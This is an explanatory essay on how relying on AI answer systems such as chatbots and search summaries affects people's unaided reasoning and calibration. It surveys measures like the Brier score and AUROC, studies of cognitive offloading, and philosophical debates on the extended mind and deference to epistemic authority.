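# How reliance on AI intermediaries affects users' independent reasoning and long-run calibration

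## What an AI intermediary does, and how calibration is measured

An AI intermediary is an AI system that gives people an answer in place of the source material. Examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. People have always learned most of what they know through intermediaries such as teachers, doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, uses the term "knowledge intermediaries" for those who carry information from experts to citizens, and includes AI among them. Researchers disagree about how AI intermediaries affect people's ability to reason when no AI is at hand, and their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches the share of their answers that are right.

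A lot of people now get information this way. Google said that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). That figure includes many people who never asked for a summary, because the summaries appear by default. ChatGPT, which people have to open on purpose, had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to the research firm Sacra.

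### From a list of sources to one answer

An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Ranking is a form of selection, but the user still opens the pages, sees who wrote them and may notice that two of them disagree. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search, uses a Gemini model to split one question into many related searches and then write a single reply with supporting links. The system retrieves, selects and compresses information and chooses the wording, and it can leave something out at any of these steps. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, worry that search, filtering, synthesis and presentation may merge into one interface, which leaves the user fewer occasions to check anything.

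Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best measurements of how AI intermediaries change the material that reaches users, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. In December 2025 they put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, to AI Overviews and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model. Among the queries that best represent real users, 51.5% produced an Overview. On average, only 18% of the sources in either the Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both, which amounts to two or three shared sources when each has about nine.

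Low overlap in sources isn't unique to Overviews. Google's ordinary results and Bing's overlapped even less when the same researchers compared them on 100 queries. But ordinary results leave the user to read the sources, whereas an Overview also summarizes them. It shows three sources unless the user clicks for more. For debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots, 33.4% of Overviews opened with a yes or a no. Small changes of phrasing ("what's" for "what is") changed the Overview's sources more than they changed the ordinary results, and when the sources changed, the text tended to change too.

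Compression can also hide how little evidence supports a claim. One Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. It cited several sources, but Grossman and colleagues found that only one, a satirical sports account on Facebook, had made that claim. Someone reading a list of search results would have had a fair chance of noticing that the source was satirical.

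An AI intermediary can omit sources without anyone intending to mislead users. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that ordinary search and the Overviews both used repeatedly. All 21 block the crawler setting that lets Gemini draw on their pages, and Google respects the block. A person reading Gemini's answer isn't told which publishers are missing. These percentages are a year old and will have changed, but the way blocking leads to omissions changes more slowly.

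Managed output, or curated output, is an answer shaped by choices, by the system or its developer, about what to include, soften, rank or withhold. Every AI answer is managed to some degree, but answers vary in opacity, which is how far the user is unable to see how the answer was produced or what it omits. The original pages are often still one click away. A Pew study cited by EconoTimes found that people click ordinary results less when a summary appears, though it did not establish that the summary was the cause.

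### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means acting on or believing an AI's answer. Researchers now separate reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A person who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will over-rely on the system whenever it is wrong.

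Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or judging, to an outside aid, which can be as simple as a shopping list. It is a broader and more neutral idea than automation bias, which is the habit of accepting automated advice without checking it. Someone can offload a great deal without automation bias if they check the results.

To measure reliance, researchers mostly borrow a set-up from older work on human advice. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, published in 2025, describes two common scores. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so a person who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way. Neither score measures whether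 the participant was right to move. To judge that, the experimenter needs the correct answer and has to count both over-reliance and under-reliance, since a participant who ignores all advice never over-relies but may still do badly.

Researchers score the same behaviour differently even when they know the correct answer. Suppose a participant's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the participant sticks with it. The traditional scoring that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as over-reliance. A newer approach excludes the case, because the participant may already have held the mistaken belief and taken nothing from the AI. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical data. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which few people do before opening a chatbot at home.

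### Calibrated about what?

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) gives the usual definition of calibration: when a perfectly calibrated person reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments, about 70% of them are right. The definition doesn't specify what the judgments are about. In work on AI, they can be about a particular answer, its source, or oneself, and it is easy to confuse them.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured people's confidence in particular answers. They showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, and called the difference the calibration gap. Other experimenters ask how sure participants are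 of their own answers, which is a separate quantity. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' confidence averaged 4.21 out of 5 for their own answers and 3.41 for the AI's.

Trust in the source is a belief about the system as a whole, roughly how often it gets this sort of question right. Self-assessed ability is a person's estimate of their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task with no AI available. Koch argues for separating output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability, because an AI can improve what a person produces without improving what they understand.

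A user whose chatbot gets nine in ten medical questions right may know that figure exactly but not know which answers are wrong. She may also wrongly believe that she could have worked out most of the answers alone. Her trust in the chatbot is then well calibrated but her view of her own ability is not, so no single number would describe her calibration. The measurement also depends on how the question is worded. If an experimenter lets her use the chatbot in a test and then asks how many questions she got right, she is estimating their joint score, which is little evidence of how well she thinks she could do without help.

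### The measures, with an example

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a psychology experiment on how people judge their own performance, calculates it this way. Researchers can ask for one overall estimate of the percentage correct or collect a confidence rating for each answer. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* accepts both methods.

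The Brier score works answer by answer. It takes the gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, squares it, and averages over all *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *c*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. His version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and his figures are double those on the 0-to-1 scale now common.

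Now suppose someone answers 100 questions, says she is 90% sure of each, and gets 70 right. Her overconfidence is 20 points. Each right answer costs her (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Had she said 70% throughout, the score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, with perfect calibration. Yet she would still have had no means of telling her good answers from her bad ones. That ability is discrimination, and it takes a different pattern of ratings to show it:

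| Stated confidence (70 of 100 right in every case) | Overconfidence | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 20 points | 0.25 | None |
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | None |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | Fair |

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives a formula that explains the differences. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. With 70% of answers right, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. The first row adds a penalty of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The last row has no penalty and a credit of 0.06.

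A common measure of discrimination alone is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect; the last row of the table has an AUROC of 0.79. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that language models judging their own factual answers mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by discarding the answers it is least sure of also discards 52% of the correct ones. The same trade-off applies to a person deciding which of a chatbot's answers to believe.

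Discrimination can also be excellent when overconfidence and the Brier score are poor. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60% of answers right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But she is 26 points overconfident, and her Brier score of 0.262 is worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% every time. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones wouldn't show up in a single overall self-rating, which is why Fleming and Lau want ratings for each answer.

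These measures can mislead when comparing people with and without AI, because they depend on how hard the task is and an AI makes it easier. If the woman who says 90% whatever happens uses an AI that lifts her from 70 right answers to 90, her overconfidence disappears and her Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, though she has learned nothing about her own judgment. Without the AI, her 20 points of overconfidence return. Fleming and Lau recommend measures that judge discrimination relative to performance, and a claim that AI has improved or damaged people's self-knowledge is much weaker without some correction of this kind.

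### Where opinion divides

One view holds that steady reliance on AI weakens the ability to reason without it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) name this "cognitive deskilling" as a risk in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. The opposite view is that reliance is a sensible division of labour. It starts from a point they also make, that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone already depends on what others know. A third view is that the main harm comes from filtering that users cannot see, which lets small errors of belief go uncorrected and add up.

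Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do people reason worse once the AI is gone? Can they tell when an AI-assisted answer is right, and do they get better at it with practice? Can they allow for an omission when nothing on the screen indicates that something is missing? If the findings are discouraging, how much of the problem comes from how current systems present their answers, which designers could change?

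## The case that relying on AI weakens independent reasoning

The view that steady reliance on AI weakens reasoning combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that ready answers take away practice. The second is that instant help changes how much effort a task seems to deserve, so people give up sooner. The third is that checking an AI's work takes the same skills that people stop using when the AI does the work. The fourth is that people whose skills have weakened ask for help more often, which weakens their skills further.

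### Practice and patience

The most familiar argument is that relying on AI deprives people of practice. People learn to reason through problems by attempting them, getting stuck and finding out where they went wrong. Learning researchers call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow students down but build lasting skills. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez et al., 2026) argues that generative AI can remove these difficulties, so that students hand in equally good or better work but learn less from it.

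If relying on AI weakens independent reasoning, people should get worse at the skills they hand over to it. Someone who lets a chatbot write her code but still does her own statistics should get worse at coding and not at statistics. People who ask for hints should lose less than people who ask for answers, and those who go back to practising should recover. The claim would fail, at least for a given skill, if people who had taken answers from an AI for a year did as well unaided as similar people who had not. The harm is harder to measure in beginners than in experts, because a beginner who never acquires a skill has no earlier performance to compare against. It would show up only in a comparison with beginners who did the work themselves.

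People could also reason less well without losing any skill, because they stop trying sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that when an AI routinely finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, and ten minutes of unaided work starts to feel like a lot. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and stop feeling better off. They add that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of, which would harm their estimates of their own ability as well as their patience. In their randomized trials, people did worse on problems once the AI was gone, but the trials did not test either explanation.

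If AI use reduces people's patience rather than their skill, they should quit early even on problems they can solve and on tasks AI never helped them with, such as reading a difficult book. The effect could appear within minutes, which is too fast for a skill to fade, and might be gone the next morning. An experimenter could ask people how long a problem ought to take, before and after they use AI. If their answers didn't change, that would count against Liu and colleagues' explanation even if people did quit sooner, since they might just be annoyed at losing a tool.

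### Bainbridge on checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London's psychology department, explained why checking what a machine does is harder than it sounds. Such checking is a common answer to worries about fading skills. Bainbridge discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong.

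Operators lose skill when they only monitor an automated plant. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, but one who has spent months monitoring may overshoot and set the process swinging back and forth. Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet they take over only when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They may also fail to notice the fault, since even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens.

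Bainbridge's more serious point was that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, using more information and working faster. The operator therefore can't check those decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept.

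Of these two arguments, only the one about fading skills supports the view that reliance erodes reasoning. The other would apply even to an expert in full practice who had just started using the computer, and it gets stronger as AI improves, whether or not users' skills change.

Neither argument applies perfectly to chatbots. Bainbridge's operators sometimes had only seconds to act, while someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has much longer. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, and 114 of them described checking an AI's output against outside sources. But 58 described obstacles to checking, such as not knowing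 enough about the subject to tell whether an answer was right. Bainbridge also remarked that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'", which fits chatbots better than anything she wrote about monitoring.

Her argument implies that people who are better at a task unaided should catch more of an AI's errors in it, and that heavy users should catch fewer as their own skill declines. This part of the case would fail for any task where beginners with a search engine caught as many errors as experts did, because checking would not depend on skill at the task. It would also fail if people could still spot errors after losing the ability to produce the work, as many people can follow a language they no longer speak well.

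### When a loop becomes a spiral

Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students hand over their thinking to AI, get worse at working alone, and so need the AI more. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Liu and colleagues describe a similar loop for effort, in which each use of the AI makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more attractive.

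The downward spiral that Choudhuri and colleagues warn of could level off. Suppose a student makes one extra request for help each week, and the resulting loss of skill eventually leads her to make another half a request a week. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the total increase levels off at two requests a week. Her reliance would keep growing only if each extra request led to at least one more. To tell which case applies, researchers would have to measure both how use affects skill and how skill affects use.

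Testing whether losing skill leads people to rely more on AI requires following the same people over time. If it does, then among students who start out using AI equally, those whose unaided skill drops should later ask for more help than those whose skill does not drop. Rising use alone would not show this, because people also use AI more when it gets better.

### The surveys

Three surveys did much to spread the idea that AI is making people think less. Lee and colleagues recruited people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also said whether each of six kinds of thinking took more or less effort than it would have without AI. They reported less effort for understanding and organizing information in 79% of the examples where the question applied, and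 for evaluating the quality of ideas or work in 55%.

With each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported thinking critically were roughly halved. Confidence in one's own ability was associated with higher odds. These results are consistent with the view that AI erodes independent reasoning, but also with people behaving sensibly. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do so, and saw no reason to think hard about it. Workers should be more confident in AI on tasks where it is reliable, and those are the tasks where checking is least worthwhile.

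Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. He calculated that cognitive offloading accounted for about 60% of the association. This is the weakest of the three surveys, although it has the largest sample. Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and almost half had doctorates. The eight critical-thinking questions ask people to rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare sources or how confident they are at spotting fake news. The questionnaire contains no reasoning problems to solve, although Gerlich describes the scores as coming from assessments like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which does.

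Four of those eight questions are about how critically people treat information from AI tools. Someone who uses AI a lot because she trusts it will tend to score lower on these, even if she reasons well about everything else. The five questions on offloading are about search engines and digital devices, and never mention AI.

Gerlich also reports two different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The first would mean that AI use statistically accounts for 24% of the variation in critical-thinking scores, and the second 46%. *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table, which had duplicated the table next to it, but left both correlations unchanged.

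Choudhuri and colleagues used established questionnaires to survey 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. They asked about reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), critical thinking, and "need for understanding" (a drive to know why something works). A student one standard deviation higher on AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more, enjoyed technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers used AI more. Science courses tend to reward the last three of these qualities.

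The pattern was about as strong among students in their later years of study, and among those with more AI experience, as among the others. Choudhuri and colleagues take this as a sign that students won't become careful users just by gaining experience. The exact estimates may be unreliable, because several fall outside their own printed confidence intervals.

### Why the surveys cannot show cause

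These surveys recorded what people believe about their own thinking, not how well they perform without AI. Heavy users may think less than they used to, or they may only notice it more because they have read that AI makes people lazy. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused an easier task with less critical thinking. Self-reports can also contradict each other. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 about dependence on AI. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, but as a group they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires for it. Participants also described feeling their abilities waste away, which is a reason to test whether those abilities have declined.

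All three surveys questioned people only once, so even perfect measures couldn't establish the direction of cause. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues define the need for understanding as a stable difference between people, yet their statistical model treats it as a result of AI use. If it is stable, the more natural reading is that students who don't much care why a method works are quicker to ask a chatbot for the answer. Lee and colleagues likewise found that workers with a stronger general tendency to reflect were more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI, which suggests that much of the difference between people predates their AI use.

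Outside pressures could produce the same pattern. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 workers said they lacked the time to think critically. One, who worked in sales, risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. A deadline gives people a reason to use AI and a reason to reflect less, so the two would go together even if neither affected the other. Gerlich's calculation about offloading can't rule this out, because Gerlich assumed that AI use comes before offloading, and offloading before weaker thinking.

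In the loop that the erosion view describes, people with weaker skills ask for more help. If that is true, heavy users will reason less well on average even if AI has never harmed anyone's reasoning. The surveys would therefore look much the same whether or not AI use also weakens skills. They still give the view some support, since it would have been harder to hold if heavy users had described themselves as more reflective. But separating the two effects requires measuring the same people repeatedly or, better, running experiments that randomly assign who gets the AI, as Liu, Bastani and others have done.

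### Changed effort or lost capacity

The best objection is that people do less of some kinds of thinking but haven't lost the ability to do it. Lee and colleagues' own findings support this. Workers reported spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it, and less on solving problems and more on fitting the AI's solution to their needs. For example, a nurse who used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients checked it against her hospital's guidelines, which doesn't suggest that she could no longer have written it herself. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought carefully before deciding that it needed no changes. People who report less effort could be doing the same thinking with better support.

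Proponents of the erosion view reply that the new work depends on the old skills. The nurse can judge a leaflet because she learned nursing without a chatbot. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983 about automated plants, which relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Liu and colleagues argue that handing over an early skill can block later ones. A child who leaves fractions to a calculator and never masters them will struggle with algebra. Lee and colleagues describe the shift in effort but share some of this worry, arguing that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will get too little practice to do it well.

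Some evidence also suggests that AI does not simply shift workers' effort from doing tasks to checking the results. If it did, evaluation should usually feel harder with AI, but in Lee and colleagues' survey it felt harder in only 16% of the examples where workers rated it. However, these ratings measure perceived effort, not ability, and many of the tasks were trivial.

The reply is more convincing about learners than about people like the nurse, who already have the skill and may maintain it through other parts of their work. Bainbridge also thought experienced operators could avoid decline. She suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator.

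## The case that relying on AI is a sensible division of labour

Practising by hand, as Bainbridge suggested, takes time, and defenders of reliance on AI ask why anyone should spend it on something a machine does better. Most people can't set a broken bone or grow their own food, and they live better for leaving both to others. Defenders can accept that some unaided skills will fade. They claim that people who hand work to a reliable source end up with more accurate beliefs than people who insist on working everything out themselves, and that this accuracy matters more than what people can do alone. The case draws on a philosophical argument that tools can be part of the mind, on earlier aids such as writing and calculators, and on a debate about when to defer to a better-informed source.

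### Tools as part of the mind

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that thinking doesn't always happen entirely inside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, but turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, so players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that an outside process is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened in the head.

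Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as she believed it before she recalled the address.

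Four features make Otto's case clear. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get the information in it, automatically accepts what he finds, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it earlier. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably lack several of these features, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them.

For a heavy user, a chatbot on a phone has the first two features. Most of its answers lack the last one, because the user has never seen them before, although Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this feature was necessary. Automatic acceptance is more awkward, because someone who believes whatever a chatbot writes comes closest to having extended her mind but is also a clear case of automation bias. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark predicts that people will get used to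 extending their minds with more personalized AI, as long as it is properly integrated with what the brain already knows.

If this is right, testing people without their AI is a poor way to find out how well they think, just as taking away Otto's notebook would be a poor way to test his knowledge of New York. Clark and Chalmers also answered the objection that tools are easy to lose. They argued that brains also stop working properly when people are asleep or drunk, and that what matters is whether the resource is usually there when someone needs it. Even so, New Scientist reports that Clark worries power cuts or cyberattacks could leave people without the AI services they have come to depend on.

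The extended mind argument is about where thinking happens, and thinking that happens in a notebook can still be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin's notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, but he walks to the wrong street. Accepting the argument also doesn't commit anyone to welcoming AI in classrooms. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) starts from extended cognition and still concludes that AI could leave students doing less thinking.

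Defenders of reliance don't need the extended mind thesis. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival "embedded" view, on which tools support thinking without becoming part of the mind. If this view is true, an accurate notebook helps Otto just as much. Defenders still need a reason to think that the source is reliable.

### Writing and calculators

*How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* recounts Socrates' warning, recorded by Plato, that writing could weaken memory and genuine understanding. Gutoreva and colleagues, who worry about AI, accept that earlier mental aids often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without any general decline. But nobody tested Greek memories before and after writing spread, so the precedent shows only that a society can give up a mental habit and still prosper.

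Calculators are a better precedent, because researchers ran controlled studies as schools adopted them. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators improved both calculation and problem-solving when pupils could also use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder either skill.

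This supports the division-of-labour view, with the large qualification that teachers in these classrooms were still teaching arithmetic. An adult who hasn't done long division since school, by contrast, has probably lost much of the skill and doesn't miss it.

Calculators also differ from chatbots in ways that make them safer to rely on. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and its user still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends, so someone who asks a chatbot which mortgage to take may leave the judgement to it as well as the arithmetic. People don't have to use chatbots that way. Rosen (2026) reports in *Is AI making us dumber?* that AI tools that guide people instead of giving them answers may help them keep their skills.

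### Deferring to a more reliable source

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that it is often rational to let someone else's judgement replace one's own. As Baril explains in a review of the book, an epistemic authority is a source that a careful person lets stand in for her own judgement on some subject. Its verdict replaces her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, which philosophers call preemption. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering whether one is in a hurry or might be fined. The driver still has those reasons, but they play no part in her decision.

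According to Zagzebski, a person should defer to a source when she judges, as carefully as she can, that believing it will serve her better than working the matter out herself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so the source need not be human. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate predictions can make an AI system a genuine expert, but the main argument for deference requires only that the system be accurate.

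The Track Record Argument, as Lackey (2018) calls it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a woman knows that a source is right more often than she is, and gives its opinion extra weight without always following it. She makes mistakes as rarely as the source when she sides with it, but as often as she did before when she overrules it, so she would do better to follow it every time.

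Zagzebski also compares people with rats at predicting a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, and if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### Noticing that an authority has failed

Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to notice that the authority is wrong. For example, a churchgoer who trusts her pastor on moral questions might hear from the pastor that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is outrageous only in light of everything else she knows about women, which is the evidence she is supposed to set aside.

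Zagzebski anticipated something like this. On her view, if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can do so only by comparing the prescription with what she already believes about pills. That is ordinary weighing of evidence, which preemption was meant to replace.

Lackey also thinks the Track Record Argument fails by its own standard, because following a source except when it is clearly wrong would work better than following it every time. She warns that people who lose faith in an authority after years of deferring to it will have stopped gathering evidence and listening to opposing views, leaving them little to fall back on. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word alongside other evidence, as a jury does with an expert witness.

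Deference has another drawback, even when the authority is right. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer on a colleague's word, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. A doctor who passed on an AI's diagnosis might be in the same position.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends deference against Lackey. Someone who defers to an authority sets her own reasons aside but still has them, so the authority's claim can still strike her as absurd. But he thinks this feeling is poor evidence, because plenty of true claims feel absurd to people who don't know the subject. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone makes it 12 metres longer. Most people guess that it would still lie almost on the ground, but it would hang about 1.9 metres above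 it all the way round. A person who overruled every AI answer that felt absurd would reject the correct answer here. Grundmann would have her look for evidence that doesn't depend on her own grasp of the subject, such as whether other experts agree.

His version of preemption also applies only when the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks. Chatbot users often have such evidence. A patient remembers how her rash looked last week, while the chatbot has only what she typed. Even a strong defender of deference would therefore want her to use some of her own judgement.

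Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and sides with Lackey's camp. He proposes that users defer to a proven system unless they see one of four warning signs: the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system has a record of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it, or the user has evidence that its answer probably doesn't take into account. In practice this isn't far from Grundmann's position, because a user who sees no warning sign defers.

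Warning signs may be harder to see in an AI than in a person. Lange argues that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which can express doubt and explain its answer. But according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), merely seeing an explanation may lead people to trust an AI, even when the explanation's content is random and unrelated to the answer. Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can at least tell which one explains things better. This is a risky way to choose between chatbots, which can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one.

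### When overruling the AI helps

Some arithmetic shows how much Lackey's exception is worth. Suppose a user gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right alone, and an AI gets 90% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is just as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Out of 100 questions, the results would be:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
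| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

She and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right about 27 of them. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80 on average, which illustrates Raz's point.

She can do better by choosing well, up to a maximum of 97, since both of them are wrong on three questions. But if she catches 5 of the AI's 10 errors and wrongly overrules 5 of its 90 correct answers, she still scores 90, the same as if she had accepted every answer. She gets no improvement even though her discrimination is respectable (an AUROC of about 0.72), with half of the wrong answers rejected and fewer than 6% of the right ones. With only two wrong overrulings, she would have scored 93.

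A better AI makes this harder. If the AI were right 99% of the time and she still caught half of its errors, she would gain by overruling it only if she wrongly rejected fewer than about one in 200 of its correct answers. Lackey is right that a policy with exceptions can beat complete deference, but only for a user who is very good at picking the exceptions.

### What a faded skill costs

Suppose now that relying on the AI has cut the same user's unaided accuracy from 70% to 60%. She follows the AI whenever she has it, and then gets 90% right. If *p* is the share of questions she must handle alone, her overall accuracy is 90 − 30*p* percent, which is above the 70% she would have managed had she never used an AI, as long as *p* is less than two thirds. Someone who carries a phone can consult the AI on well over a third of her questions.

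The comparison makes reliance look slightly better than it should, because it leaves out the option of using the AI while practising enough to keep the skill. If a tenth of her questions come up when she doesn't have the AI, she gets 87% right overall, and she would have got 88% with that practice. For many skills, people could reasonably decide that one percentage point isn't worth the hours.

Practising without AI is worth the hours when mistakes made alone are especially harmful, as they were for Bainbridge's plant operators. If a mistake made alone does ten times as much harm as one made with AI, the break-even share of questions that come up without AI falls from two thirds to one sixth. A student who never gets beyond 50% alone because of AI, when she would otherwise have reached 70%, would lose overall if more than half of her questions came up without it.

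### What the examples take for granted

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient, but people and AI may find the same questions hard. If the user were right only where the AI was also right, she couldn't correct any of its errors, and overruling it could only lower her score. If instead she were right on every question the AI got wrong, she could in principle reach 100. Her score of 70 and the AI's score of 90 are compatible with either case. Relying on AI could also make their errors overlap more over time, because a user who has learned most of what she knows about a subject from one chatbot will tend to share its mistakes.

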